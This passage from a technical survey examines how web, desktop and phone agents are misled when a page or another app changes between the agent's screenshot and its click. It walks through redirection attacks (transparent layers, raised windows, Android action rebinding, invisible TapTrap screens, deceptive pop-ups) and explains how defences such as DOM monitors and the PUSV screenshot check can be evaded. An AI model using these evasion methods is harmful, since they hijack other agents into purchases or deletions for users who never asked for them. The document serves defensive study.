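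| Expiring state | A one-time password expires; a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that tells people from programs) times out | None |

In the ticket case, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600. The page shows $500 when the agent looks and $700 when it clicks. The next page doesn't display the new price, so the agent can't notice the increase there either.

The fixed schedules make the test repeatable, but they mean DynWeb measures whether an agent can go wrong, not how often it would on ordinary pages. Two of the real cases are also rather harsh, because the agent only has to report a live price, and anyone who takes several seconds to answer will sometimes give an old figure.

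### Element clicks resist moving targets

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on all 14 cases. The results depended almost entirely on how the agent clicks.

| Agents | How they click | Interface changes (5 cases) | Data changes (7 cases) | Expiring state (2 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, WebVoyager, Browser-Use | On elements | Resisted all | Failed all | Failed both |
| Midscene | At coordinates, although it also reads the page's structure | Failed all | Failed all | Failed both |
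| Anthropic's computer-use-demo, OpenAI's sample app, Cua, UI-TARS-desktop, Bytebot, Agent-S | At coordinates | Failed all | Failed all | Failed both |

As in the calendar example, element clicks keep their target when the page shifts. If the target is gone, the click usually fails with an error instead of landing on something else. A structured description of the page doesn't help if the agent then clicks at coordinates. Midscene does this, and it failed every interface case.

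The protection depends on how the website builds its pages. A carousel with a separate element for each advertisement leaves A in the DOM after it slides out of view. If a site instead reuses one element and replaces its picture and link, an element click meant for A will open B.

These results are consistent with the larger losses that Wu and colleagues found for agents that act on page elements, including WebVoyager and Browser-Use. DynWeb counts wrong actions, so an agent that stops because it can't find its element passes, though it would fail Wu and colleagues' test.

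### The right button at the wrong price

Element clicks didn't help when the ticket price rose, because "Buy" was still the right button. The agents would have needed a check, like an assertion in a software test, that compared the price with the user's limit again just before the click.

A server can stop accepting an expiring code while the text on the page stays the same. Suppose a login code changes every 30 seconds and the website rejects the old one immediately. An agent that needs 10 seconds per step sees the code, types it 10 seconds later and clicks "Submit" 10 seconds after that. If it first saw the code at a random moment, the code will still be valid on submission only a third of the time. Typing the code and pressing Enter in one batch would raise that to two thirds. A failed login harms the user less than an expensive ticket does, but Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent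 that keeps retrying can get stuck in a loop or lock the account.

### Logging changes between the look and the click

Their defence watches the page during the model's thinking time:

1. When the harness captures the page, it starts two change detectors that are built into browsers. *MutationObserver* reports changes to the DOM, and *ResizeObserver* reports changes in the size of elements.
2. While the model is thinking, the monitor logs added and removed elements, changed text, changed sizes, and changes to attributes such as an element's id, style class, link address or disabled state.
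3. Just before the action, the harness checks the log.
4. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead. If it contains any change, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this monitor to OpenAI's sample app and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as failed if any run went wrong. All 14 cases failed without the monitor, and none failed with it. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step, compared with 5 to 15 seconds of thinking.

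Every case still failed when the model's instructions included a warning to be careful about page updates. The model can't respond to a change that happens after its screenshot is taken.

### A cancelled click is not a finished task

The drop from 100% to 0% measures only wrong actions. All 14 cases contain a change that matters, so a program that cancelled every action would also score 0%. Jiang and colleagues did not test the monitor on pages with only harmless changes, and they report no false abort rate in the main results or the appendices.

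Some of the successes may be of little use to the user. Yahoo Finance updates share prices every few seconds during market hours, so a monitor that cancels an action after any text change will rarely let an agent act if it thinks for ten seconds. The user avoids an outdated price but may get no price at all. The monitor would also cancel a timely submission on a login page with a visible countdown, because the countdown text changes every second.

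The defence also makes it easier to stop an agent from completing its task, which Jiang and colleagues list among an attacker's possible goals. Against this monitor, a hostile page could do so by changing a single word every second.

### Changes that leave no record

The browser documentation suggests that the monitor would miss some dangerous changes. According to W3C's *Resize Observer*, the specification for the second detector, the detector observes changes to an element's size, so an element that moves without changing size produces no record. SitePen's *Exploring the Resize Observer Proposal* adds that the detector does not respond to CSS transforms, a common way to move or scale an element without rearranging the rest of the page.

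MutationObserver could record some of these movements, but the harness has to specify which attributes to watch. Jiang and colleagues wanted to ignore cosmetic changes such as a new background colour, and the attributes they name don't include `style`. But a script can also position an element directly through `style`. Suppose the calendar page swaps the same-sized "Confirm" and "Delete" buttons by changing only their `style`. No element appears or disappears, and no text or size changes, so the log stays empty. A click at the old coordinates of "Confirm" then deletes the booking.

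An overlay can have the same effect. The monitor would detect a new overlay, since adding one changes the DOM. But if the page raises an existing layer above a button, the button's size doesn't change, so ResizeObserver wouldn't detect the covering layer. Jiang and colleagues expect that it would, reasoning that the layer changes the outlines of the elements underneath.

Watching `style` as well would catch the swapped buttons, but it would also cause more false aborts, because many pages use that attribute for harmless animations. It still wouldn't catch an animation that runs entirely from the page's stylesheet. Both detectors also miss other changes. A script can set the number in a quantity field without altering the DOM, a frame from another website can change its own contents, and a code can expire on the server.

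The monitor stopped every carousel case, so those carousels presumably changed something else that it logs. The gaps described here follow from how the detectors work and still need to be tested separately.

### The remaining 0.13 seconds

A change can also come after the monitor's last check. Jiang and colleagues model an attacker who schedules one change without knowing exactly how long the agent will think. If the thinking time is equally likely to be anything from $a$ to $b$ seconds, and the remaining gap lasts $w$ seconds, the attacker's best chance of hitting the gap is

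$$p_{\max} = \frac{w}{b-a} \qquad \text{for } w < b-a.$$

If thinking times range from 10 to 15 seconds and the gap is 0.13 seconds, the predicted success rate is 2.6%, or 26 in 1,000 attempts. In the experiment, a change scheduled at 13 seconds succeeded twice in 1,000 trials and a change at a random moment succeeded three times, about a tenth of the prediction. A gap of only 10 to 15 milliseconds would produce these results, so most of the 0.13 seconds may be useless to an attacker. Actual thinking times also don't follow the model exactly.

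But both strategies rely on a timer, and an attacker may not have to guess when the agent will click. A mouse click normally begins with moving the pointer to the target, and a script on the page can respond by placing another button under the pointer before the press. This change comes after the monitor's last check, however long the model was thinking. Playwright's check during an element click would detect the switch, but Playwright skips that check for a coordinate click.

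A website that controls the whole page could make "Continue Reading" open the subscription form from the start, so it doesn't need to change the page while the agent is thinking. The monitor is therefore more useful against accidental changes and against parties that control only part of a page, such as advertisers.

### How often a busy page would stop the agent

A rough calculation shows what these aborts could cost. Suppose changes occur at random moments, on average once every $\tau$ seconds. The chance of at least one change in an interval of $T$ seconds is

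$$P = 1 - e^{-T/\tau}.$$

If a page changes once every 30 seconds on average, it has a 28% chance of changing during a 10-second gap and a 0.4% chance during a 0.13-second gap. The monitor removes nearly all the exposure by cancelling the 28% of steps in which the page changes, so only about one twenty-step task in 800 would finish without an interruption.

Taking a new screenshot and trying again is less disruptive than alerting the user. Each step would then need 1.4 tries on average, which would add about 80 seconds to a twenty-step task. On busier pages, retrying soon becomes impractical.

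| Average time between changes | Chance of a change in 10 s | Chance of a change in 0.13 s | Average tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 28% | 0.4% | 1.4 |
| 10 s | 63% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 5 s | 86% | 2.6% | 7.4 |
| 1 s | Over 99.99% | 12% | About 22,000 |

Most of these aborts would probably be false. If one change in 20 affects the agent's action, then on the page that changes every 30 seconds, the agent risks a wrong action in 1.7% of steps. The monitor would abort those steps and another 27% in which the change was harmless, which is about 16 false aborts for each useful one.

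Many real changes cluster just after a page loads, so waiting for the page to settle before taking the screenshot would avoid some of them. A faster model also helps. Cutting thinking time from 10 seconds to 3 lowers the abort rate in the first row from 28% to 10%. Website developers could also reserve space for advertisements that load late and keep them away from important buttons.

### Checking only what the action depends on

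A narrower check would cause fewer false aborts, and Google has written one for the agent built into Chrome. The code is in Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Chrome is based. The browser stores the page content from the agent's last observation, which a code comment says is "for TOCTOU check". Before a coordinate click, the browser looks up which element was at that position in the stored observation, then runs a hit test on the live page to find which element the click would reach now. If the two elements differ, the browser can refuse the click.

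In the calendar example, the stored observation has "Confirm" at (840, 612), but the hit test finds "Delete" there, so the browser would refuse the click. A change elsewhere on the page, such as a ticking clock, would not cause a refusal. Coordinate clicks otherwise lack this hit test. For an element click, the browser checks whether something else covers the target. If the target has only moved, the browser records the move and clicks the target in its new position.

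The check can refuse a harmless coordinate click if a website has replaced "Confirm" with an identical new button, because the original element no longer exists. If the browser has no record of what was at the position, it lets the click through. If the browser setting that controls refusals is off, Chromium's code logs a mismatch but does not stop the click. The code compares elements, not their text, so it allows a click on a ticket whose price has risen from $500 to $700.

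Han's web agent uses a different summary of the page to tell whether an action had any effect. This "fingerprint" contains the address, title, number of elements, length of the text, scroll position and keyboard focus. Clocks and carousels don't change it, but it also didn't change when one tooltip (a small pop-up note) replaced another of the same length. If it were used as a check before a purchase, it could miss a price change from "$500" to "$700" for the same reason. Han later added a comparison of the text itself for some actions.

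| Change while the model is thinking | Monitor by Jiang and colleagues | Han's original fingerprint, if used before a click | Chromium's check of a coordinate click |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new overlay covers the target | Stops the click | Stops it if the overlay changes the number of elements or the text length | Stops the click |
| Two equal buttons swap places through `style` | Misses it | Misses it | Stops the click |
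| The price rises from $500 to $700 | Stops the click | Misses it | Misses it |
| A clock advances elsewhere on the page | False abort | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| A code expires on the server only | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

None of the three would be enough alone. A hit test combined with an exact comparison of the price would catch the first three changes and ignore the clock, provided the agent's software can identify the price as important.

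Any such comparison has to use the live page. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, gives each snapshot of a page a revision number and rejects actions based on an older snapshot. In a small test, another program changed the selected option on a page from A to B. The system rejected both outdated actions when it had taken a new snapshot. Otherwise, it accepted both and applied B, although the agent still intended A. It accepted them because the first snapshot was still the latest one on record, so its number was still valid.

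### A short freeze or a click with a condition

Jiang and colleagues want two browser features, a freeze and a conditional click, that would close the gap left by outside checks. A freeze would stop changes to part of the page, such as the area around the target, while the rest stayed usable. The agent's software could freeze the area, check it, click and release it. The freeze would have to be brief, because if it lasted for all ten seconds of thinking, the page might still show a bid of $500 after the real bid had reached $700, and the time left on a login code would keep running out behind the frozen display.

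Alternatively, the agent could send the click with a condition, such as that the target's identity, position or a summary of its attributes hasn't changed. If the condition no longer held, the browser would return an error instead of clicking, and the agent would look again. Chrome runs a check with a similar purpose for its own agent, but websites and outside agents have no standard command for requesting one.

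The usefulness of a conditional click depends on its condition. "Click 'Buy' if the price is still $500" would stop the purchase if the price rose to $700, but also if it fell to $480, a price the user would welcome. "Click 'Buy' if the price is at most $600" matches the user's instruction, but it is harder to write because the software has to translate the user's request into a test of the right number on the page.

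Neither proposal controls what happens on the website's server. If the server has raised the price to $700 but the page still displays $500, the condition holds and the customer pays the higher price.

### Letting the website carry out the check

WebMCP, a proposed web standard from Google and Microsoft, lets agents use a website without clicking. The website offers its functions as *tools*, which are named commands with a description and defined inputs. In an example from Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP*, a booking page offers a command called `bookSlot`, which takes a date, a time, a name and an email address. The agent supplies these values, and the page's own code makes the booking. An advertisement that loads late can't intercept the command, because the command has no position on the screen.

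WebMCP could also solve the ticket problem. An airline could offer a purchase command that takes a maximum price as an input, and its server could compare that with the current price as part of the sale. This would combine the check and the use, as the operating system does when it checks permission while opening a file. But the airline has to include that input, because a command that takes only a flight number and a name would still buy the ticket at $700.

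In late 2026, WebMCP is still experimental. Chrome's documentation, updated in October, describes it as a proposed standard that may change (Google Chrome, 2026). From Chrome 149, websites can test the unfinished feature with real visitors through an "origin trial". *Google and OpenAI Want Your Site to Talk to Agents* (Nabors, 2026) reports that the trial runs through version 156 and that ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP. Microsoft's *WebMCP* gives 17 November 2026 as the end date of the trial in its Edge browser. The draft comes from a W3C community group and isn't on W3C's track for official standards. Its developers removed or moved several commands during the year, so early adopters had to rewrite their code.

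Even a finished standard would help only on websites that adopt it. According to Google Chrome, an agent must visit a site to learn whether it offers tools, and complex sites will probably need new code. Each website also writes the names and descriptions of its own tools, so a hostile site could describe a purchase as a search. A site can ask the user to confirm a sensitive action, but a dishonest site has no reason to do so.

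## Another program changes what lies under the click on desktops and phones

Safeguards such as DOM monitoring cover only the web page. On a desktop, a click goes to whichever window is on top at that position, and on a phone, a tap goes to the app in the foreground. Another program can change either one while the agent is choosing its next action, without changing the page. This can happen by accident. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone agent that answers a call because the call came in just before it tapped to send a message. Most of the research, though, is about programs that do this on purpose.

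### A gap of several seconds

Xu timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks involving files, a terminal and a browser on a Linux desktop. The observation-to-action gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With only ten tasks, the average is rough (95% confidence interval about 3.9 to 9.1 seconds). Some gaps are much longer, such as the 35.2 seconds another model took in one of Xu's later trials.

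Xu assumes that the attacker's code is already running on the desktop with the user's ordinary permissions, for example because the user installed a malicious program or browser extension. The attacker can't alter the agent's code or instructions, or tamper with its connection to the model. But a program with the user's permissions can usually delete the user's files itself, without waiting for an agent to click. An attacker gains more by redirecting an agent on a phone, where the operating system isolates apps from one another.

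### Where the clicks landed

In each trial, the screen changed one second after the screenshot. Xu tried three kinds of change:

- **A visible overlay:** The agent saw a normal desktop. By the time it clicked, there was a banner in the corner, a warning dialog in the middle, or a window over the whole screen.
- **A raised window:** The agent saw a shop's checkout page with a "Place Order" button. A window with a label such as "Confirm Transfer $9,999" then covered the button and received the click.
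- **A transparent page layer:** The agent saw the same checkout page. The invisible layer received the click and sent the order form to the attacker's address.

The banner and the dialog redirected none of Claude's clicks. The banner wasn't in the way, and the dialog mostly stopped the agent from continuing. The table shows how often the other changes succeeded. Each figure is based on 45 trials.

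| Change after the screenshot | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window covers the whole screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A window rises over "Place Order" | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer covers the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

A full-screen window covers every position, so the 15 trials in which it failed with Claude probably involved steps without a click, such as typing a command.

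The raised window was only 80 pixels high, and Xu had placed it where Claude usually clicks. Claude aimed at the centre of the button, 247 pixels from the top of the screen, and the window's lower edge was at 295. Qwen3.6-plus clicked between 300 and 316, just below the window, and always missed it. According to Xu, GPT-4o clicked between roughly 290 and 350, but 26 of its 45 clicks landed on the window, more than that range suggests.

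Qwen's 0% doesn't show that it is safe, because it clicked more than 50 pixels below the centre of the button and so probably missed the real "Place Order" as well. Xu expects the attack to succeed almost every time if the window is placed to suit each model. The transparent layer covered the whole page, so a model's aim made no difference.

These models are no longer the newest, but reading the screen better would not have helped them, because each screenshot was accurate when the agent received it.

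The Linux desktop in the study always draws its dock, the bar of program icons, above ordinary windows. So in a pilot test, the attacking window could not cover the dock and received none of the clicks. An operating system could protect its own confirmation buttons in the same way.

### From a notes app to a purchase

Android runs each app in a *sandbox*, which blocks it from reading other apps' data. An app also needs the user's permission for sensitive functions such as sending text messages. An agent can operate all the apps, so an attacker who redirects its taps can get around both restrictions. Qian and colleagues call this attack "action rebinding".

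In their main example, the user asks the agent to write something down in a malicious notes app. The agent sees the button for a new note and decides to tap it. Before it does, the notes app brings a shopping app to the front, which Android allows without any special permission, so the tap lands on "Purchase" instead.

They tested six open-source agents, whose average gaps ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds depending on the agent and the task. Redirecting a single tap worked every time with every agent. Some of the 15 harmful tasks, such as deleting all the user's files, needed several taps in a row. Every agent carried out at least ten of the 15, and two carried out all of them. None of VirusTotal's 67 malware scanners flagged the attacking app, since it contains no harmful code and only opens other apps.

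Some of the agents read the screen's structure and choose an element, but then tap the coordinates of its centre. By then a different app occupies that position, so they fail the same way Midscene did on changing web pages.

Several features that should make agents more dependable helped the attacker. When an agent notices that it is in the wrong app, it usually returns to the original one and carries on, which gives the attacker another tap to redirect. Restricting an agent to certain apps made it return even more directly. Qian and colleagues also note that a forced pause for extra reasoning lengthens the gap.

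Confirmation dialogs helped because the agent takes a new screenshot before answering. When a dialog about deleting files had nothing to do with the task, the six agents approved it in one of 60 trials. When the attacking app had first given them a plausible reason to delete files, they approved it in 34 of 60. In those 34 trials the agent saw the dialog and misjudged it, so tying the tap to the screenshot would not have prevented the deletion.

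A search for overlays wouldn't detect the shopping app, because it is a genuine app and nothing covers it. Qian and colleagues note that agents don't verify which app receives their input, but the agent's software could record which app was in the foreground when it took the screenshot, and cancel the tap if a different app is there now. This check would probably cause few false aborts, since apps seldom replace one another within a few seconds unless something has gone wrong. It should also catch the incoming call, but not a change within a single app.

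### A payment form behind a blog button

A website can redirect a click without any program on the user's machine. Jones, Severi and colleagues demonstrated this with Operator, a browser agent from OpenAI, in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025). The user asked Operator to enter a blog and summarize the latest post. The agent saw one button, "Enter the blog", and clicked it. The click reached a hidden form from another website and triggered a simulated payment in the user's logged-in session. The agent did not ask the user to confirm.

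Jones and colleagues at Microsoft reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since added protections. They describe a single demonstration and give no success rate.

They classify the case as a time-of-check to time-of-use error. However, an attack like this doesn't need a change between the screenshot and the click, because the form can be hidden in the page from the start. In that case, comparing two screenshots finds no difference, and a log of DOM changes stays empty. Jones and colleagues recommend checking, at the moment of the click, that a button's appearance matches what it does, and requiring a fresh login for payments.

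### PUSV's three checks before each click

Xu's defence, which compares a fresh screenshot with the old one just before each click, is called pre-execution UI state verification, or PUSV. Any of three checks can cancel the click:

1. **The area around the click:** PUSV cuts a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click position from both screenshots and cancels the click if their similarity is below 0.92.
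2. **The rest of the screen:** It counts the pixels outside this square whose brightness has changed by more than 20 on a scale from 0 to 255. If they make up more than 0.2% of the total, it cancels the click. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, a changed area of 64 by 64 pixels is about the limit.
3. **The list of windows:** It cancels the click if a new window has a title containing one of five terms, such as "security" or "warning".

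The first check uses a standard measure called structural similarity, or SSIM. For two small image areas $x$ and $y$, with average brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

One pair of factors compares brightness and the other compares the pattern of light and dark. Identical areas score 1. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

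PUSV takes less than 0.1 seconds and doesn't call a model, so it doesn't depend on the agent's own perception. With Claude as the agent, it stopped all 180 clicks in the trials with visible changes, 135 with overlays and 45 with the raised window. The first check caught every raised window and 30 of the 45 full-screen windows. The second caught the other 15 full-screen windows, the banners and the dialogs.

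The window list wasn't needed for any of the 180. One of its five terms is "zenity", the name of the program that displayed the test dialogs, and a real attacker could use a different title. The list also didn't reveal the raised window, because that window was already on it before becoming visible.

The two checks may overlap more than Xu suggests. Xu concludes that the second check alone would have missed the raised window, because the change lay inside the square that this check ignores. But the window was 210 pixels wide and the square only 160. Based on the published positions, about 7,200 changed pixels, or 0.35% of a full-size screen, lay outside the square. That should have been enough to cancel the click.

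### Why a transparent layer defeats every screenshot comparison

PUSV stopped one of the 45 clicks on the transparent layer with each of the three models, and only because an unrelated animation had changed 0.4% of the screen. The reason is in how a browser draws overlapping elements. If a layer has colour $L$ and opacity $\alpha$, and the page behind it has colour $P$, the screen shows

$$C = \alpha L + (1 - \alpha)P.$$

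For a fully transparent layer, $\alpha$ is 0, so $C = P$ at every pixel. The screenshot is identical with and without the layer.

Any comparison of the two screenshots then gives the same result for the attacked page as for a harmless page that hasn't changed. A threshold strict enough to stop the attack would also stop every click on an unchanged page. More pixels, a better similarity measure or a second model given the same images would not help.

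A hit test would still reveal the layer. Xu proposes that PUSV also check the DOM, while keeping its screenshots to catch other programs' windows.

### How much the 180 interceptions prove

Judging by the trials without the defence, only 75 of the 180 clicks that PUSV stopped would have gone to the attacker, 30 on the full-screen window and 45 on the raised one. In the 45 trials with a banner in the corner, the click would have reached the right button, but PUSV cancelled it anyway. It would also cancel the click if the banner were a harmless email notification of the same size. For an agent that only needs to press the right button, these are false aborts.

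The trials also repeat a few situations many times, with three tasks for each of four kinds of visible change and 15 trials per combination. The change always came one second after the screenshot, usually seconds before PUSV took its own. No trial tested a change in the short gap between PUSV's screenshot and the click.

Xu's similarity limit of 0.92 leaves less room for error than Xu states. Scores for the raised window ranged from 0.41 to 0.89 across models and tasks, so the highest was only 0.03 below the limit. Xu gives the margin as at least 0.28, which matches the full-screen window's score of 0.632. Harmless changes scored 0.97 or more, so the limit had to fall between 0.89 and 0.97. Xu set it using 50 harmless trials and 30 attacks, all on one kind of desktop.

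An important change can also barely affect the score, because SSIM is normally the average of scores for many small areas. When the ticket's price rises from $500 to $700, only one digit changes. If that digit is 10 pixels wide and 16 high, and the areas are 7 by 7 pixels, the change affects about 1.4% of the square around the click. Even if the affected areas had no similarity, the average would be about 0.986, well above the limit. The digit is also far too small for the whole-screen check to detect, so PUSV would let the agent buy the more expensive ticket.

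### False aborts on a quiet desktop

Xu's 30 harmless trials without a false abort still allow a true rate of nearly 10% per click. At that rate, the chance of at least one false abort in a twenty-click task would be

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

The trials with the transparent layer give a better estimate. PUSV can't detect the layer, so these trials were equivalent to tests on an unchanged page. PUSV cancelled three of 135 clicks across the three models, or 2.2%. At that rate, it would interrupt about 36% of twenty-click tasks. Xu acknowledges that the animation that caused the one cancelled click with Claude would also occur without an attacker.

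All these trials took place on a quiet test desktop. A 300-by-250-pixel animated advertisement can change 3.7% of the screen, about 18 times PUSV's limit. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found that agents completed fewer tasks on changing web pages with PUSV than without it, because comparing pixels can't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that matters.

PUSV therefore suits a dedicated desktop where little moves and a wrong click would be costly.

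### Protections designed for people

Redirected clicks were a problem for people long before agents. *Clickjacking*, called *tapjacking* on Android, means tricking a user into clicking something they didn't mean to. Most protections are built into the control that receives the click, such as a payment button that refuses a suspicious press. They can protect a genuine button that an attacker wants the agent to press, but they don't help when the attacker's own window receives the click, because the attacker won't include them.

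**Visibility checks** let a web page confirm that people can see its button. web.dev's *Trust is good, observation is best* describes one built into Chrome for content embedded in another site, such as an advertisement. The browser reports an element as visible only if it can guarantee that nothing covers it and no effect hides it. An element at 99% opacity fails, so the check also rejects some harmless elements. It should work for agents as well as people because it doesn't depend on who clicks. The hidden payment form in the blog case could have used it to reject the click.

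**Filtering of obscured touches** is a similar protection on phones. An app can tell Android to block taps on a button while another app's overlay covers it. According to Android Developers, Google's documentation site, Android doesn't block these taps by default when the overlay covers the surroundings but leaves the button itself free. The filter also doesn't block the tap on "Purchase" in the shopping app, because that button is in full view when the tap arrives.

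Android 16 has a stricter option that lets an app mark a screen as sensitive, which stops other apps from reading or operating it through Android's accessibility functions unless they are declared accessibility tools. Many phone agents work through these functions, so marking a bank's confirmation screen as sensitive would block both redirected taps and the taps the user wanted. Other agents send taps through Android's debugging connection, which the documentation doesn't mention.

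An agent also can't reliably recognise an imitation by looking at the screen again. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026), a study of attacks on phone agents, notes that Android gives third-party agents no trusted sign to distinguish a genuine system dialog from one drawn by another app.

### An invisible app in the foreground

*TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that filtering touches through overlays cannot catch, because it uses no overlay. It abuses the animations that Android plays when one screen replaces another. The user sees a harmless app, but a different, nearly invisible screen is already in the foreground and receives the tap. That screen could be a request for camera permission.

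Beer and colleagues examined 99,705 apps from Google's app store and found that 76.3% were vulnerable and none was using the attack. In a test with 20 people, every participant failed to notice at least one version of the attack. Android limits these animations to three seconds, but ScienceBlog reports that a flaw let them last up to six, and that Android 15 was still vulnerable in June 2025.

The study tested people, not agents. An attacker hardly needs invisibility to fool an agent that doesn't look at the screen between its screenshot and its tap. Invisibility would help against a defence like PUSV, though, because PUSV's second screenshot would still show the harmless app. Six seconds is longer than the average gap between screenshot and tap for the two fastest agents that Qian and colleagues measured. Checking which app is in the foreground should detect the attack, because that check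 doesn't rely on the screenshot.

### A delay that suits people is too short for agents

When a browser shows a permission dialog just as a user clicks, the user may accept it before noticing it. Browsers therefore ignore clicks on some dialogs for a short time after they appear. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* suggests about half a second for small dialogs and three seconds for large warning pages. It also says that many of the browser's own controls still lack protection against clickjacking.

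These delays are based on how quickly people react. On Mozilla's bug tracker, a Firefox developer worried that half a second was too short and preferred one second, but called an earlier two-second delay "ridiculous". The sample code from web.dev counts a click only if the button has been visible for at least 0.8 seconds.

An agent's gap is longer than all of these. In Xu's checkout trials with Claude, the gap averaged 4.06 seconds and the window appeared after one second, so it had been on the screen for about three seconds when the click arrived. A permission dialog that appeared at the same moment would have become active well before the click. A fixed delay would have to be longer than 15 seconds to protect the slowest phone agent, and people would not tolerate waiting that long.

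Zager (2023), in *Web-Facing Change PSA*, announced that Chrome would discard clicks on a frame from another website if the frame had moved recently, because the user probably didn't intend them. This may not protect an agent, whose click can arrive so long after the movement that the frame no longer counts as recently moved. When Chrome does discard a click, it does so silently, so the agent would have to discover from the next screenshot that nothing had happened.

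The table shows how the main protections should perform in the cases above. The first two entries under "Screenshot comparison" are Xu's results, and the rest follow from how each protection works.

| What the agent sees | What receives the click | Screenshot comparison | Button refuses clicks while covered or hidden | Button has a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Place Order" | The attacker's raised window | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
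| "Place Order" | The attacker's transparent layer | Misses it | No effect | No effect |
| "Enter the blog" | A hidden payment form | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| The button for a new note | "Purchase" in a shopping app | Stops it | Misses it | Misses it |
| A harmless app | An invisible permission request | Misses it | Misses it on Android | Misses it |

A delay could work for agents if it depended on what the agent had observed instead of on a fixed time. Let $t_v$ be the moment since which a control has been continuously visible, $t_c$ the time of the click and $t_o$ the time of the agent's screenshot. A dialog designed for people accepts a click after a delay $d$, when $t_c - t_v \ge d$. A dialog designed for agents would instead require

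$$t_v \le t_o,$$

so that the control was already visible when the agent looked. "Purchase" would then refuse the tap meant for the notes app, however long the agent had been thinking, and a person would not have to wait 15 seconds. The agent's software would have to pass the time of its screenshot to the browser or the phone, and the control would have to remain unchanged as well as visible. It still couldn't stop a click on the attacker's own window.

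Chromium's other suggestion, two clicks in different places, works for agents without changes. An agent that takes a new screenshot between the clicks sees the screen again before the second one, as with the confirmation dialogs on Android. The agent loses this protection if it plans both clicks from one screenshot.

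## Pop-ups and deceptive controls that the agent sees and chooses to click

A deceptive page can mislead the agent into clicking the wrong thing without redirecting the click. Suppose the office calendar shows a box with the text "Approval incomplete. Click here to finish", but the button in the box cancels the booking. The agent reads the text correctly, believes it, and cancels the booking by clicking exactly where it intended.

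The checks described above would all allow this click. The box was already there when the agent took its screenshot, so a fresh screenshot looks the same. An element reference points to the button the agent chose, and a hit test confirms that this button will receive the click. The binding condition doesn't hold either, because $\text{Bind}(a, s_{\text{check}})$ and $\text{Bind}(a, s_{\text{use}})$ are the same button. A hit test can even push the agent towards the box, because if the box covers the real "Confirm" button, the test blocks any click on "Confirm" until the agent deals with the box.

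### The 2025 pop-up study

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) measured how often agents click deceptive pop-ups. Each pop-up had a headline that echoed the user's task, an instruction to click, and a label such as "OK" that made it look like a button. For agents that also read a text version of the screen, the pop-up had a matching text description.

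The researchers added the pop-ups to 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a pop-up was on the screen, the agents clicked it in 86% of steps on average, with rates from 62% to 100% depending on the model and environment. Each click only wasted a step, but average task completion still fell from 34.7% to 18.5%.

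The text in the pop-ups caused most of the clicks. When Zhang and colleagues left the boxes blank, agents clicked them in less than 4% of steps. In their main test, they assumed that the attacker knew the user's request. When the headline was based on a guess at the request from the screen, the click rate fell to between 8% and 54%.

Simple defences did little. Telling the agent to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. A more specific warning reduced GPT-4 Turbo's click rate on desktop screenshots from 93% to 52%, but GPT-4o's rate on websites fell only from 62% to 60%. Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" left every rate above 55%. Repeating the warning at every step worked best, cutting clicks to 5.9% of steps in the one setup where it was tested. But the agent still clicked a pop-up at least once in 32% of tasks, and it completed only 8% of them, compared with 18% without pop-ups.

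In one case, the model wrote that it would click the "From" field on an airline's website but then gave the coordinates from the pop-up's instruction, so not all of these clicks were errors of judgement. Comparing the stated target with the element at those coordinates would have caught this error.

### Newer models and quieter deceptions

Pop-ups that tell the agent where to click are a form of prompt injection, in which text from an outside source gives the model instructions. Developers now train models to resist it. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers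 with 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark.

But many deceptive pages give the agent no instructions. A shop can add a warranty to the cart or pre-tick a consent box. Designers use the term *dark patterns* for interfaces like these, which steer people towards choices they wouldn't otherwise make.

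*Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) introduces WebDecept, a test with 45 shopping tasks and seven kinds of deception. The agents received a screenshot and the accessibility tree, and clicked on elements. Their instructions included either a brief warning about untrustworthy websites or detailed safety rules, such as checking the cart and the total before paying. The table shows how often two of the five models acted unsafely after reaching the deception.

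| Deception | GPT-5.1, brief warning | GPT-5.1, detailed rules | Claude Sonnet 4.5, brief warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up with a discount offer | 0% | 0% | 62% | 41% |
| Pop-up tailored to the user's task | 2% | 0% | 100% | 89% |
| Link that leads to another website | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrequested item in the cart | 100% | 11% | 100% | 27% |
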